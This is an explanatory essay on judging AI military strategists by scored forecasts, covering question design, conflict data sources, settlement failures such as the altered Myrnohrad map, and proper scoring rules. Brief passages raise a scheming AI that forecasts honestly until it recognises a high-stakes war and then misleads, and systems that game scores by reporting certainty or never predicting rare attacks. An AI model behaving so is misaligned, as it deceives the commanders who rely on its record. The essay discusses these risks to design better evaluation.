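# Scored forecasts as a track record for AI military strategists

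## Why wars give a strategist too short a record, and what scored forecasts would add

An AI strategist is an AI system that proposes or chooses military plans above the level of a single engagement, such as where to open a front, which of two cities to relieve first, or when to offer a truce. It plans campaigns, which are connected series of military operations toward one strategic aim. A campaign takes months or years and adds only one success or failure to the strategist's record, so a commander has very little evidence for deciding whether to trust the system. One possible remedy is to have the strategist also give probabilities for many smaller events that can be checked, such as battles, crises and an adversary's next moves. The commander could then judge it by the accuracy of those forecasts in place of the campaigns it has not fought.

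### The missing record

Long before computers, commanders had to decide whether to trust plans that looked reckless. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives the example of the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Ulysses S. Grant wanted to march his army deep into Confederate territory, cut loose from his own supply lines and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman, a very able general, predicted defeat but did his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill, a professor at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, expect advanced AI systems to produce plans that look as reckless as Grant's did, with explanations that nobody can verify in the time a war allows. Sherman, however, "knew and trusted his superior", and Hill and Blair write that trust "is earned through results".

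An AI strategist will not collect such results soon. Wars are infrequent, and a system's success in a naval blockade is weak evidence of how it would do in a land war in winter. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the system that planned a campaign may be out of service before the campaign ends. Even a good record over a few campaigns could be luck, since a planner with a 50% chance of winning each one would win at least three out of four about 31% of the time.

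Even after a war ends, it is hard to judge the strategic advice behind it. *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, paraphrases from memory a diplomat's view of the American war with Iran. The diplomat argued that the United States misjudged Iran's resilience and countermoves, presumably with AI's help, so AI must have been useful for operations but poor at strategy. That conclusion rests on one war and presumes that AI advised on strategy at all, and the diplomat cites no specific advice. Even if the advice were known, the war's outcome would not show whether it was good. A failed plan may have been the best one available, as Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit*, and a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations.

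Military institutions have looked for substitutes. In a project called MilBench, the US Army War College gave commercial AI models the oral examination that its own students take, and no faculty member failed any of them. The exam tests how well a model can discuss strategy with an examiner, and no enemy takes part. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends sharing performance metrics with testing experts to help justify continued use of decision-support systems, but leaves open what to measure in a strategist.

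Hill and Blair propose running several independently developed AIs on the same problem. If the AIs agree, the plan goes to the commander; if they disagree, a human investigates why. They take the idea from artillery, where crews fire only when separately calculated solutions match, then correct their aim by watching where the shells land. But their proposal has no equivalent of watching the shells land. It checks only whether the AIs agree, and systems trained on similar data could all be wrong together. Scored forecasts would add the missing check by comparing each AI's predictions with what happened.

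### From events to a score

A scored forecast is a probability that a forecaster states before an event and that a fixed rule grades once the outcome is in. Applied to an AI strategist, the proposal is a chain of five steps:

1. Someone turns events into questions with a deadline and exact criteria, for example whether a given army will still hold a given town on 1 March.
2. The strategist states a probability for each question, and may revise it as news arrives.
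3. After the deadline comes the question's resolution: a judge settles it as yes, no or a value, under rules fixed in advance.
4. A scoring rule compares the probability with the outcome. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so that lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.
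5. The commander reads the average score as evidence of strategic judgement.

Forecasting tournaments already carry out every step of the proposal through scoring. The new step is to treat the score as evidence about a strategist. The proposal depends on two claims.

Scored forecasts would build a strategist's record much faster than wars alone. A single campaign can supply dozens of questions, and the strategist can also forecast wars in which its own side has no part. How much faster the record grows is hard to estimate, because forecasters' errors on questions about the same war tend to be correlated, so a hundred such questions may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

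The other claim is that accurate forecasting is evidence of planning skill, the ability to devise and choose actions that achieve an aim against an opponent. This is plausible because a planner has to judge whether the enemy will reinforce a sector, how long an ally will hold out and when the roads will freeze, and one who is badly wrong about such things will choose badly. But someone may see clearly what is coming and have no idea how to change it. If forecasting and planning are separate skills in this way, a record of scored forecasts could grow quickly without showing how well a strategist plans.

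A good score would probably lead commanders to rely more on a system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people relied more on advice from systems when they had heard, or seen for themselves, that the systems were more accurate. Those experiments used narrow formats, such as yes-or-no cues, that are very different from a staff discussion. Still, they suggest that a published score would increase trust whether or not it measured the right thing, so the second claim needs checking before anyone publishes the score.

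### A forecast, a plan and an outcome

An invented case shows how a plan, a forecast and an outcome differ. An army must open a mountain road to a besieged town before snow closes it on 1 December. The AI strategist's plan is a feint at the western pass, followed by an advance through the eastern one. Its forecasts are a 70% chance that the enemy will move its reserve brigade west by 12 November and a 60% chance that the road will be open by 1 December. The outcome is that the enemy moves the brigade, but a flood takes out a bridge and the road stays closed.

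The scoring rule can be applied at once, giving a penalty of 0.09 for the forecast about the brigade and 0.36 for the forecast about the road. The commander cannot tell from these scores whether the eastern pass was the right choice. That would require knowing what would have happened at the western pass or with an airlift, which nobody can observe.

Now suppose the strategist had proposed a hopeless frontal assault and given it a 5% chance of opening the road. The assault fails, and the forecast scores 0.0025, which is close to perfect, even though the strategist's plan was bad. A second system that only watched and proposed nothing could have earned the same score by making the same forecast.

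Luck affects forecasts too. An event forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten, so one miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But a forecaster can make hundreds of forecasts, enough for the luck to average out.

The same gap between forecast and plan may help explain why officials make so little use of forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says decision-makers have historically neglected them partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. A general who hears that an operation has a 60% chance of success still doesn't know what would raise it to 80%.

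### How political forecasting came to keep score

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) uses a story about Kenneth Arrow to show how seldom institutions check the forecasts they pay for. Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was a young statistician with the US Army in the Second World War when he discovered that its month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He warned his superiors. The reply was that the commanding general already knew that, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

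The psychologist Philip Tetlock had by then spent years checking experts' predictions. He recruited some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and collected about 28,000 predictions from them on matters such as inflation, elections and the chance of open war in Korea. On average they did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

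The average concealed a difference between two groups of experts. Those Tetlock named hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere and readily called things certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing. The foxes, who drew on many sources and talked in probabilities, had modest foresight. Qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish the two groups. Someone choosing a strategic adviser therefore cannot rely on confidence or credentials in place of a score.

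Gardner and Tetlock imagined keeping running tallies of forecasters' accuracy, and holding policy debates in which advocates on each side say in advance what outcomes their approach will produce and what evidence would make them admit error. They were writing about human pundits and policymakers, but the proposal to score an AI strategist's forecasts is nearly the same, with the AI in the advocate's place.

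That September, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a large test of the method in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years. Its volunteers, who numbered more than 2,000 at the start, gave probabilities on 199 questions, 85 in the first year and 114 in the second. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

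The researchers assigned volunteers to different conditions at random, which allowed them to test what improves accuracy. A training module of about 45 minutes helped, and the benefit lasted all year; it taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past and to watch for overconfidence. Working in teams helped more. For the second year the project took the top 2% of first-year performers, 60 people whom it called superforecasters, and put them together in elite teams. The average Brier scores for that year were:

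| Group in the second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The tournament's version of the score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the single-gap score. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.50. In a question's first week, untrained people working alone were not far from that score, while superforecasters had already halved it.

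Superforecasters did better partly because they worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, also lists fluid intelligence, open-mindedness, a habit of making fine distinctions between probabilities, and a belief that forecasting skill can be cultivated. The superforecasters were better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, but much of their lead came from discrimination, which is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. With the addition of statistical methods for combining the forecasts, the project in its first year passed IARPA's fourth-year target, a 50% improvement on the crowd's simple average.

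The most important result for the AI proposal is that the superforecasters stayed on top. If their first-year success had been due to luck, they should have fallen back toward the average in the second year, and Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. Well under a hundred questions per person had been enough to identify people who continued to be accurate. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because working in elite teams also improved their accuracy and could have masked some decline.

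A single score can be a rough measure of skill. One question from the first year was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

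The volunteers were all observers, with no troops to move and no opponent trying to mislead them in particular. The tournament is good evidence that skill at forecasting politics is measurable, but it gives no evidence about whether skilled forecasters could have planned a military campaign.

### Who has argued for it, and who against

Others have proposed judging AI advisers by their forecasts, though mostly for advice on subjects other than war. The closest proposal is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on how society might cope with very rapid AI progress. They write that an AI system could build up a strong record on forecasts and on hard reasoning problems that people can later verify, and that the resulting trust "could even generalise to more controversial and less easily verifiable domains". This is the second claim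 in its most general form. They don't explain why the trust should carry over, and they don't apply the idea to war.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) similarly argues that if AIs start building a record early, people will be better able to judge their trustworthiness later. The essay groups forecasting with geopolitical strategy as abilities that concern understanding the world rather than building things, so a forecasting record would be some evidence of skill at strategy. It also raises two difficulties. Forecasts more than a year ahead won't resolve in time to learn from, so the essay suggests finding out which kinds of reasoning hold up over one to twelve months and relying on those for longer-range forecasts. And a scheming AI might forecast honestly in ordinary conditions but mislead people in situations it could recognise as rare and high-stakes, and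 it could easily recognise a war.

Military writers are less enthusiastic about track records. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, holds that past reliability and calibration are good grounds for trusting a system that identifies enemy vehicles, but help least when a system "generate[s] plans, predictions, or assessments of enemy intent". Nobody can know in advance whether these are right, and people may still dispute them afterwards. He wants commanders to assess how well staff and machines together adapt to their surroundings. He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because the people supervising it stop paying attention. A good forecasting record could make supervisors inattentive in the same way.

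Pfaff's list, however, mixes matters that can be settled quickly with matters that may never be. A judge can settle on Saturday whether the enemy had crossed a river by Friday, but the enemy's intention to cross may stay in dispute for decades. Much of what a strategist predicts can be worded so that it can be checked by a set date. Plans cannot, so his objection is weak against scoring forecasts and much stronger against the step from forecasts to planning.

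Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, raises a different doubt in *Myth of the AI Oracle*. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without U-2 spy flights over Cuba, and CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there because the Soviets had never done such a thing before. A system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake. Governments also react to one another's moves, whereas the weather doesn't change when people prepare for it.

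These are reasons to expect an AI strategist to forecast poorly at the moments that matter most. Scoring its forecasts is a fair way to test this, provided that such moments occur during the scoring. In a quiet period they may not, and a system that always predicted that unprecedented events wouldn't happen would then build up a very good record.

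## Turning battles, crises and adversary moves into questions with checkable answers

If a question is vague, two honest judges may settle it differently, so an AI strategist's score depends on the choice of judge as well as its forecasting skill.

### The parts of a question

If an analyst writes that violence between two militias will probably spread this summer, nobody can score the forecast. A question writer would have to fix the event, the actors, the place and the deadline, name a source of truth (the publication or dataset that decides the answer) and add a rule for ambiguous cases. "Spread" might become a week in which fighting between the militias kills at least 100 people, including at least ten on each side, and "this summer" might be 1 June to 31 August, ending at midnight in a named time zone. The writer would also have to specify who belongs to each militia and which news agencies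 must confirm the deaths.

Making a question checkable loses some of its meaning. If "Will violence spread?" becomes "Will any week have at least 100 deaths?", a wave of kidnappings across the country would not count unless a week reached that number, though most people would call it spreading violence.

The question writer also has to decide when a judge may void a question, or cancel it without an answer. Voiding can make a forecaster's record look better than it should, because confusing outcomes are often surprising ones, and a judge who voids them may remove some of the forecaster's worst scores.

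### Four specimens

The specimens below concern an invented war between Northland and Southland. The first is about a battle.

> *Will Northland's army control the whole town of Orlec on 1 March 2027?* The judge will use only front-line maps that two named institutes have marked as final. The answer is yes if both institutes' maps show Northland holding the whole municipality on 1 March and again on 4 March, and no if neither does. The judge will ignore slivers along the municipal border where the outlines do not match. If the maps disagree or one is unavailable, three judges who have not seen the forecasts will decide from dated video and satellite images by 20 March. If they cannot agree, they will void the question.

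Some of this comes from rules on Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events. Its question *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by December 31* resolved yes only if a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, showed the whole Ukrainian municipality in red. A tiny strip of grey along the border did not matter, and a second map could be used if ISW's was unavailable. The three-day wait and the use of a second map from the start are additions to Polymarket's rules, and an incident in the same town, described below, shows why they help.

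A crisis question needs a careful definition of the act itself.

> *Will Southland carry out an air or missile strike on Northland's territory between 1 and 30 April 2027 (UTC)?* A strike means that a bomb, missile or armed drone launched by Southland's forces explodes on land inside Northland's border. Disputed islands, artillery fire and cyberattacks do not count. The answer is yes if Southland's government admits the strike, or if two of three named news agencies report it as fact, not merely as one side's claim. If neither has happened by 31 May, the answer is no, and later revelations will not change it.

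The same form works for a mobilisation, with a threshold such as a published order calling up at least 50,000 reservists. The last rule will sometimes give a wrong answer. For example, a strategist that correctly forecasts a drone attack will score worse if Southland manages to deny that it happened.

When an adversary has several possible moves, the forecaster gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

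> *What will Southland's Third Corps do first between 1 and 31 May 2027?* (a) Attack the eastern pass; (b) attack the western pass; (c) withdraw its main body across the river; (d) none of these. An attack means at least one battalion crosses the front line within five kilometres of the pass. If the corps attacks both passes on the same day, the earlier attack counts; if the order is unclear, the larger one counts. By 30 June, three officers who have not seen the forecasts will decide the answer from the army's intelligence reports.

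Option (d) is needed because an enemy may do something nobody listed. But it gives the same credit to a forecaster who expected the corps to stay where it was as to one who foresaw a landing from the sea.

The numerical specimen uses ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project.

> *How many deaths in battles in Northland will ACLED record for June 2027?* The possible answers are fewer than 100, 100 to 199, 200 to 399, 400 to 799, and 800 or more. On 2 August 2027, the judge will download ACLED's data and add up the deaths in events of the type "Battles" dated 1 to 30 June. Later revisions do not count. If ACLED has not published data for all of June by 1 September, the judge will void the question.

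Narrow ranges make such a question harder to forecast, but they also mean that a few late reports can change the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, asked for a one-month count of events in ranges only 30 wide. In its final forecast, the crowd gave a 44% probability to 630–659 and 35% to 660–689, the correct range.

### The data that can settle them

ACLED's researchers record the date, place, type, actors and deaths of political violence and protests in more than 200 countries and territories. They work from media and other reports and publish weekly after an internal review (ACLED codebook, 2023). Each event keeps the same identifier when its details change, so a judge can compare two downloads to see what the researchers revised.

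ACLED publishes conflict data weekly, but a week's data may be incomplete when they first appear. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) study the delay between an event and its first appearance in the dataset in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*. A judge who counts too early will miss events, so question writers build in a wait. For a question about deaths in Africa during 2026, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, will check the data no earlier than 12 January 2027.

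ACLED (2020) calls death counts "the most biased, and least accurate, part of any conflict report". When a source gives only "dozens" of deaths, ACLED enters 12, and for "hundreds" it enters 100. A question about whether at least 150 people will die in one battle could therefore resolve as no because a journalist wrote "hundreds". When a report gives one total for a battle of several days, ACLED divides the deaths equally among the days. Questions about monthly deaths also need to define "monthly", since HDX's *Armed conflict*, a United Nations guide to conflict warnings, uses a rolling total for the past 30 days.

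The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) has a narrower category called state-based conflict. At least one side must be a government, and the dispute must concern government or territory, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project. Deaths in a fight between two militias can therefore count as battle deaths in ACLED's data but not as state-based deaths in UCDP's, so the specimen above doesn't name UCDP as a fallback. UCDP gives low, best and high estimates of deaths, and Hegre et al. (2025) tried to forecast the best estimates. UCDP publishes provisional data monthly and a more thoroughly checked version once a year, so its figure for a given month may also change.

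No record of crises is updated as quickly. The International Crisis Behavior project and the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset cover past confrontations between states, including threats and shows of force, but researchers compile them years afterwards. Forecasters can use them to check how often similar crises led to war. To settle a question about a strike next month, a judge has to rely on reports from governments and news agencies.

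Front-line maps are much faster, but analysts are still changing them while people read them. ISW (2025) says it adjusts its map of Ukraine throughout the day as information comes in, and warns that the map doesn't show battlefield changes in real time. A question with a midnight deadline may therefore be judged against a partly updated map.

### Questions from a template

Writing rules like these by hand is slow. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a public test of AI forecasting, generates many of its questions automatically. One example is whether Niger's monthly count of protests will have risen by 10% or more by a set date. Every night, its software collects new questions and the latest values from nine sources, and a language model sorts the questions by subject and removes poor ones. Every two weeks, the organisers draw a set of 1,000 questions. For each one that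 comes from a dataset, the AI system must give eight probabilities, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead.

Once a template exists, new questions take almost no work to write. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the bank when the paper appeared, but its share of any one round is smaller because the organisers draw equally from each source. If ACLED revises a monthly count, ForecastBench settles the question again with the new figure, so a forecaster's score can change long after the deadline. Revising makes the answer more accurate, but a commander who needs a record that stays the same from month to month might prefer to freeze the data on a fixed date, as the specimen does.

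Templates are less useful for producing important questions. In a country with five protests a month, one more protest is a 20% increase, so the answer may depend on whether a local reporter wrote about it. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the bank's 3,353 valid questions on security and defence. An AI system could forecast such counts very well without having to judge which pass an enemy general will attack.

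*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists this kind of skewed selection among the reasons a good benchmark result may not mean good forecasting in practice. For an AI strategist, the remedy is to start from its plans and write questions about the events they depend on.

### A plan to relieve a besieged port

Suppose an enemy has surrounded a port by land and mined its approaches. On 1 May the AI strategist proposes to attack in the north, which should draw the enemy's artillery away. The navy would then clear a channel through the mines and bring in supplies, and the army would open the coast road by 30 June. A question writer could break the plan down like this:

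| | Question | What it tests | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will the garrison have at least 20 days of food left on 20 May? | Assumption: the port can hold out | Garrison's stock records |
| 2 | Will both deep-water berths be usable on 20 May? | Assumption: supply ships can unload | Harbour survey |
| 3 | Will the neutral state on the strait let the minesweepers through by 10 May? | Assumption: the navy can get there | Neutral government, news agencies |
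| 4 | Will waves exceed two metres on more than five days from 12 to 31 May? | Assumption: the weather allows mine clearance | Public buoy records |
| 5 | Will the enemy move at least two artillery battalions north by 18 May? | Response to the northern attack | Army intelligence reports |
| 6 | Will the enemy fire an anti-ship missile within 50 km of the port by 31 May? | Response to the ships | Naval logs, news agencies |
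| 7 | Will the enemy capture any part of the harbour district by 31 May? | Response: storming the port early | Two front-line maps |
| 8 | Will the navy declare the channel clear by 22 May? | Milestone | Navy's clearance order |
| 9 | How many tonnes of supplies will ships unload by 10 June? | Milestone | Port's cargo records |
| 10 | Will army trucks use the coast road on three days running by 30 June? | The aim of the plan | Army transport records |

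The commander can see from these probabilities where the plan is most likely to fail. If the strategist gives question 5 only 30%, it is proposing a northern attack that by its own forecast will probably not work as described. Some questions apply only if the army carries out the plan. If the commander rejects the plan, nobody will clear a channel, so the judge should void question 8.

Together the ten form a question cluster. Tournament designers use clusters because the question people care about is often too large or too distant to score well by itself. They start with that question, imagine how it could turn out, and look for earlier events that would be more likely on one path than on another. Tetlock calls this Bayesian question clustering, after Bayes' rule, which gives how much each earlier event should change the forecast on the large question.

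Suppose the commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the road will open. The staff estimate that the channel would be clear by 22 May in 80% of the cases where the road later opens, and in 30% of the cases where it does not. If the navy declares the channel clear on time, the chance that the road will open becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 73\%.$$

If the navy misses the date, the chance falls to about 22%. A question whose answer was equally likely in both cases, perhaps one about the price of bread in the enemy's capital, would leave the chance at 50%. It might still be a fair test of forecasting, but it would provide no evidence about the port.

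The 80% and the 30% are the weak point because they are opinions about how the small question bears on the large one. The siege will end only once, so nobody can check them against many cases. ForecastBench runs a related test that pairs its questions and requires a probability for every combination of answers, which at least shows whether a system's forecasts reflect that two events tend to occur together. Answers within a cluster do tend to be related, and a single storm could make several of the forecasts about the port wrong at once.

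### How settlement fails

Even a detailed rule for settling a question can fail when its data source changes. Good Judgment Open's *Between 20 June 2025 and 20 October 2025, how many total fatalities* (2025) was about deaths in Libya, and its rule listed the options the judge should select in ACLED's online tool. In August, ACLED changed the tool and who could use it. The organisers asked for an accommodation and got none, so they rewrote the rule to use weekly totals, which included a few days outside the original period. The answer was between 50 and 99 deaths. The crowd had given that range a 20% chance and the next one up 71%. Good Judgment Open said it would void a similar question about the Pakistani province of Balochistan if the answer depended on daily figures it could not obtain.

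In November 2025 somebody altered the source used to settle a question. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* depended on one intersection in the town. The answer was yes if ISW's map showed any part of the intersection in red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, even if Russia later lost control of it. Users had put $1.3 million into the market. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, the intersection turned red just before the market settled, although there was no sign of a Russian advance there. Polymarket paid the winners, some of whom stood to make as much as 33,000%. The red area was gone from the map by the next morning.

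ISW confirmed on 17 November that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time. Its statement did not mention betting. 404 Media, a technology news site, connected the edit to the market in a report that The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) dates to 1 December. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That was early morning in Washington, many hours before the night ISW gives for the edit.

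ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired. The false edit and the payout are well supported, but none of these accounts confirms the suspicion that he made the edit for money.

ISW told 404 Media that it strongly objects to people using its maps to settle bets. It has since added notes to the map that mark edits as under way or final. Under the rule in the battle specimen above, a false overnight edit to one map would not have settled the question, because the judge would have waited three days and checked another map. An army scoring an AI strategist may not have to worry about gamblers, but the company selling the system would want good scores, and an enemy might want a bad strategist to get them.

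Mistakes inside the scoring system can do as much damage. World Monitor, a website that publishes AI forecasts of political and economic events, put its results online in July 2026. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, the site's founder, Habib (2026), described a ledger in which nobody could change a forecast afterwards. He reported 32 scored forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.202, and another 92 that the site had voided because their criteria were too vague.

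On 7 October 2026 Habib added a notice that an audit had found errors. The system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that should have decided them. It had also counted some forecasts more than once and scored some on a later probability instead of the one first published. Habib now calls all the figures in the post unreliable, including the number of voided questions. He doesn't say in the notice how many forecasts were affected or whether the errors made the results look better or worse.

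Using a later probability is an especially serious error, because a forecaster usually knows more as the deadline approaches. Better-established tournaments also make mistakes. HeroX, which ran a forecasting competition for IARPA, found in a routine audit that its software had left the first day's forecasts out of the scores, though this generally changed the overall averages by 0.01 or less. An army could guard against such errors by storing each forecast where the strategist and its developer cannot alter it, and by having a second judge recheck the outcomes of a random sample of questions.

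### Questions that only secret information can settle

Six of the ten questions about the port (1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10) depend on records that an army would keep secret. The questions themselves are also sensitive, since an enemy who read question 5 would learn that the northern attack was meant to draw enemy artillery away. The army could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and forecasts, which it could later use to prove that nobody had changed them, but outsiders would still have to trust the army about the answers.

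The US intelligence community ran a prediction market on its classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market opened in 2010, used points instead of money, and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020.

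Although the market was secret, it still relied on public sources to settle questions. A typical rule allowed its administrators to settle a question from BBC News, Reuters or the Economist's website, or from at least two independent reports. In controversial cases they could consult outside experts or void the question. An army could use similar rules for an AI strategist and let a small group with access to secret records settle the questions that public sources can't.

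Samotin and colleagues cite research that found the US intelligence community's prediction market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but the commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes this conclusion. Very few people used the market, and one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it.

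When Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about forecasting, 56% mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in it. One said that most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is too sweeping for military planning, where a 40% chance of losing the supply ships might stop an operation that a 20% chance would not. Another made a complaint that is harder to dismiss, that supporters of forecasting concentrated on "asking things that can be measured" and made analysis more accurate when they should have made it more useful. The RAND Forecasting Initiative once asked whether deaths in Yemen's battles would pass a set number. ACLED's data could settle the question easily, but a commander would have learned very little from it, because the crowd's final forecast was 1% and the event did not happen.

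Judges can sometimes settle looser questions. The classified market's administrators once settled all 28 questions in a set that deliberately kept the vague wording of intelligence reports without defining it. It is less clear whether other judges would have given the same answers. An army could ask such questions about the matters it cares about most, have two judges settle each one separately, and count only those on which they agree, though this would again leave out some of the most confusing events.

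## Scoring probabilities so that honest forecasts score best

Once a judge has settled the questions, the army needs a formula for grading the answers, and a bad formula gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A strategist that believed an attack was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. A developer who tuned the system to do well under this rule would teach it to report every forecast as certain.

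Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that grading schemes also tempted weather forecasters into "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than what the weather will be. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which removes the temptation.

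### Why squaring the gap works

Call the forecaster's real belief $p$ and its report $q$. The Brier score is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it does not, so the forecaster expects

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 &= p-2pq+q^2\\
&= p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The report has no effect on $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the report equals the belief. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%. Statisticians call a rule proper if a forecaster expects its best score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A proper rule removes the reward for misstating a belief, but it can't make an ignorant forecaster accurate.

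A scoring rule can easily lose this property by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, wanted a score that officials would find easier to read. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index and said it was strictly proper. The index is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. Readers pointed out that on a single question the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the plain gap between forecast and outcome, and in March 2026 the institute withdrew the claim that the index was strictly proper. The effect is small in practice. With ten independent questions, the forecast that scores best is already very close to the honest one, and the leaderboard order doesn't change because the institute takes the square root only after averaging.

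### Rare attacks and the logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. A forecast of $q$ receives a penalty of $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. This rule is also strictly proper. The forecaster that believes the probability is 70% has an expected penalty of about 0.61 if it honestly reports 70% and 0.76 if it reports 90%.

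The two rules differ most when a forecaster gives a very low probability to something that then happens:

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | no limit |

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that an enemy attacks across a quiet border. An honest forecaster, who answers 2%, has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. A system that always answers zero will never warn of an attack, but its expected score is 0.02, only 0.0004 worse. If the months are independent, there is about a 55% chance that no attack comes in 30 months, in which case this system gets a perfect score and beats the honest forecaster. Under the logarithmic score, it would get an infinite penalty at the first attack.

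With an infinite penalty, one forecast of zero would outweigh years of good forecasts if the event is judged to have happened, and the judge might be wrong, as could have happened when somebody altered the ISW's map of Myrnohrad. The usual remedy is a floor, such as treating any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. The largest possible penalty is then 6.91, and a system that always answers zero on the quiet border has an expected penalty of about 0.14 a month, against 0.10 for an honest one. However, forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million then get the same score, so the floor would have to be much lower for a question about nuclear attack in a given week.

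The right scoring rule for military warning depends on the probabilities at which commanders would act. A commander might put troops on alert if the chance of attack is above 2%, but evacuate a town only if it is above 40%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes Mark Schervish's result that a proper score for a yes-or-no event adds up the losses from bad decisions over every possible threshold, with some weight on each. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$, so a threshold of 2% counts almost 13 times as much as one of 50%.

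Decisions about warning mostly involve low probability thresholds, because an alert does far less harm than a surprise attack. That favours using the logarithmic score, with a floor, for questions about surprise attacks, and the Brier score for routine questions about towns, roads and convoys. An army could also design its own rule, with most of the weight on thresholds between 1% and 10%. The rule would stay strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds kept some weight. The army would have to choose the weights before it saw any forecasts, or it could pick weights that favoured the system it preferred.

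### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

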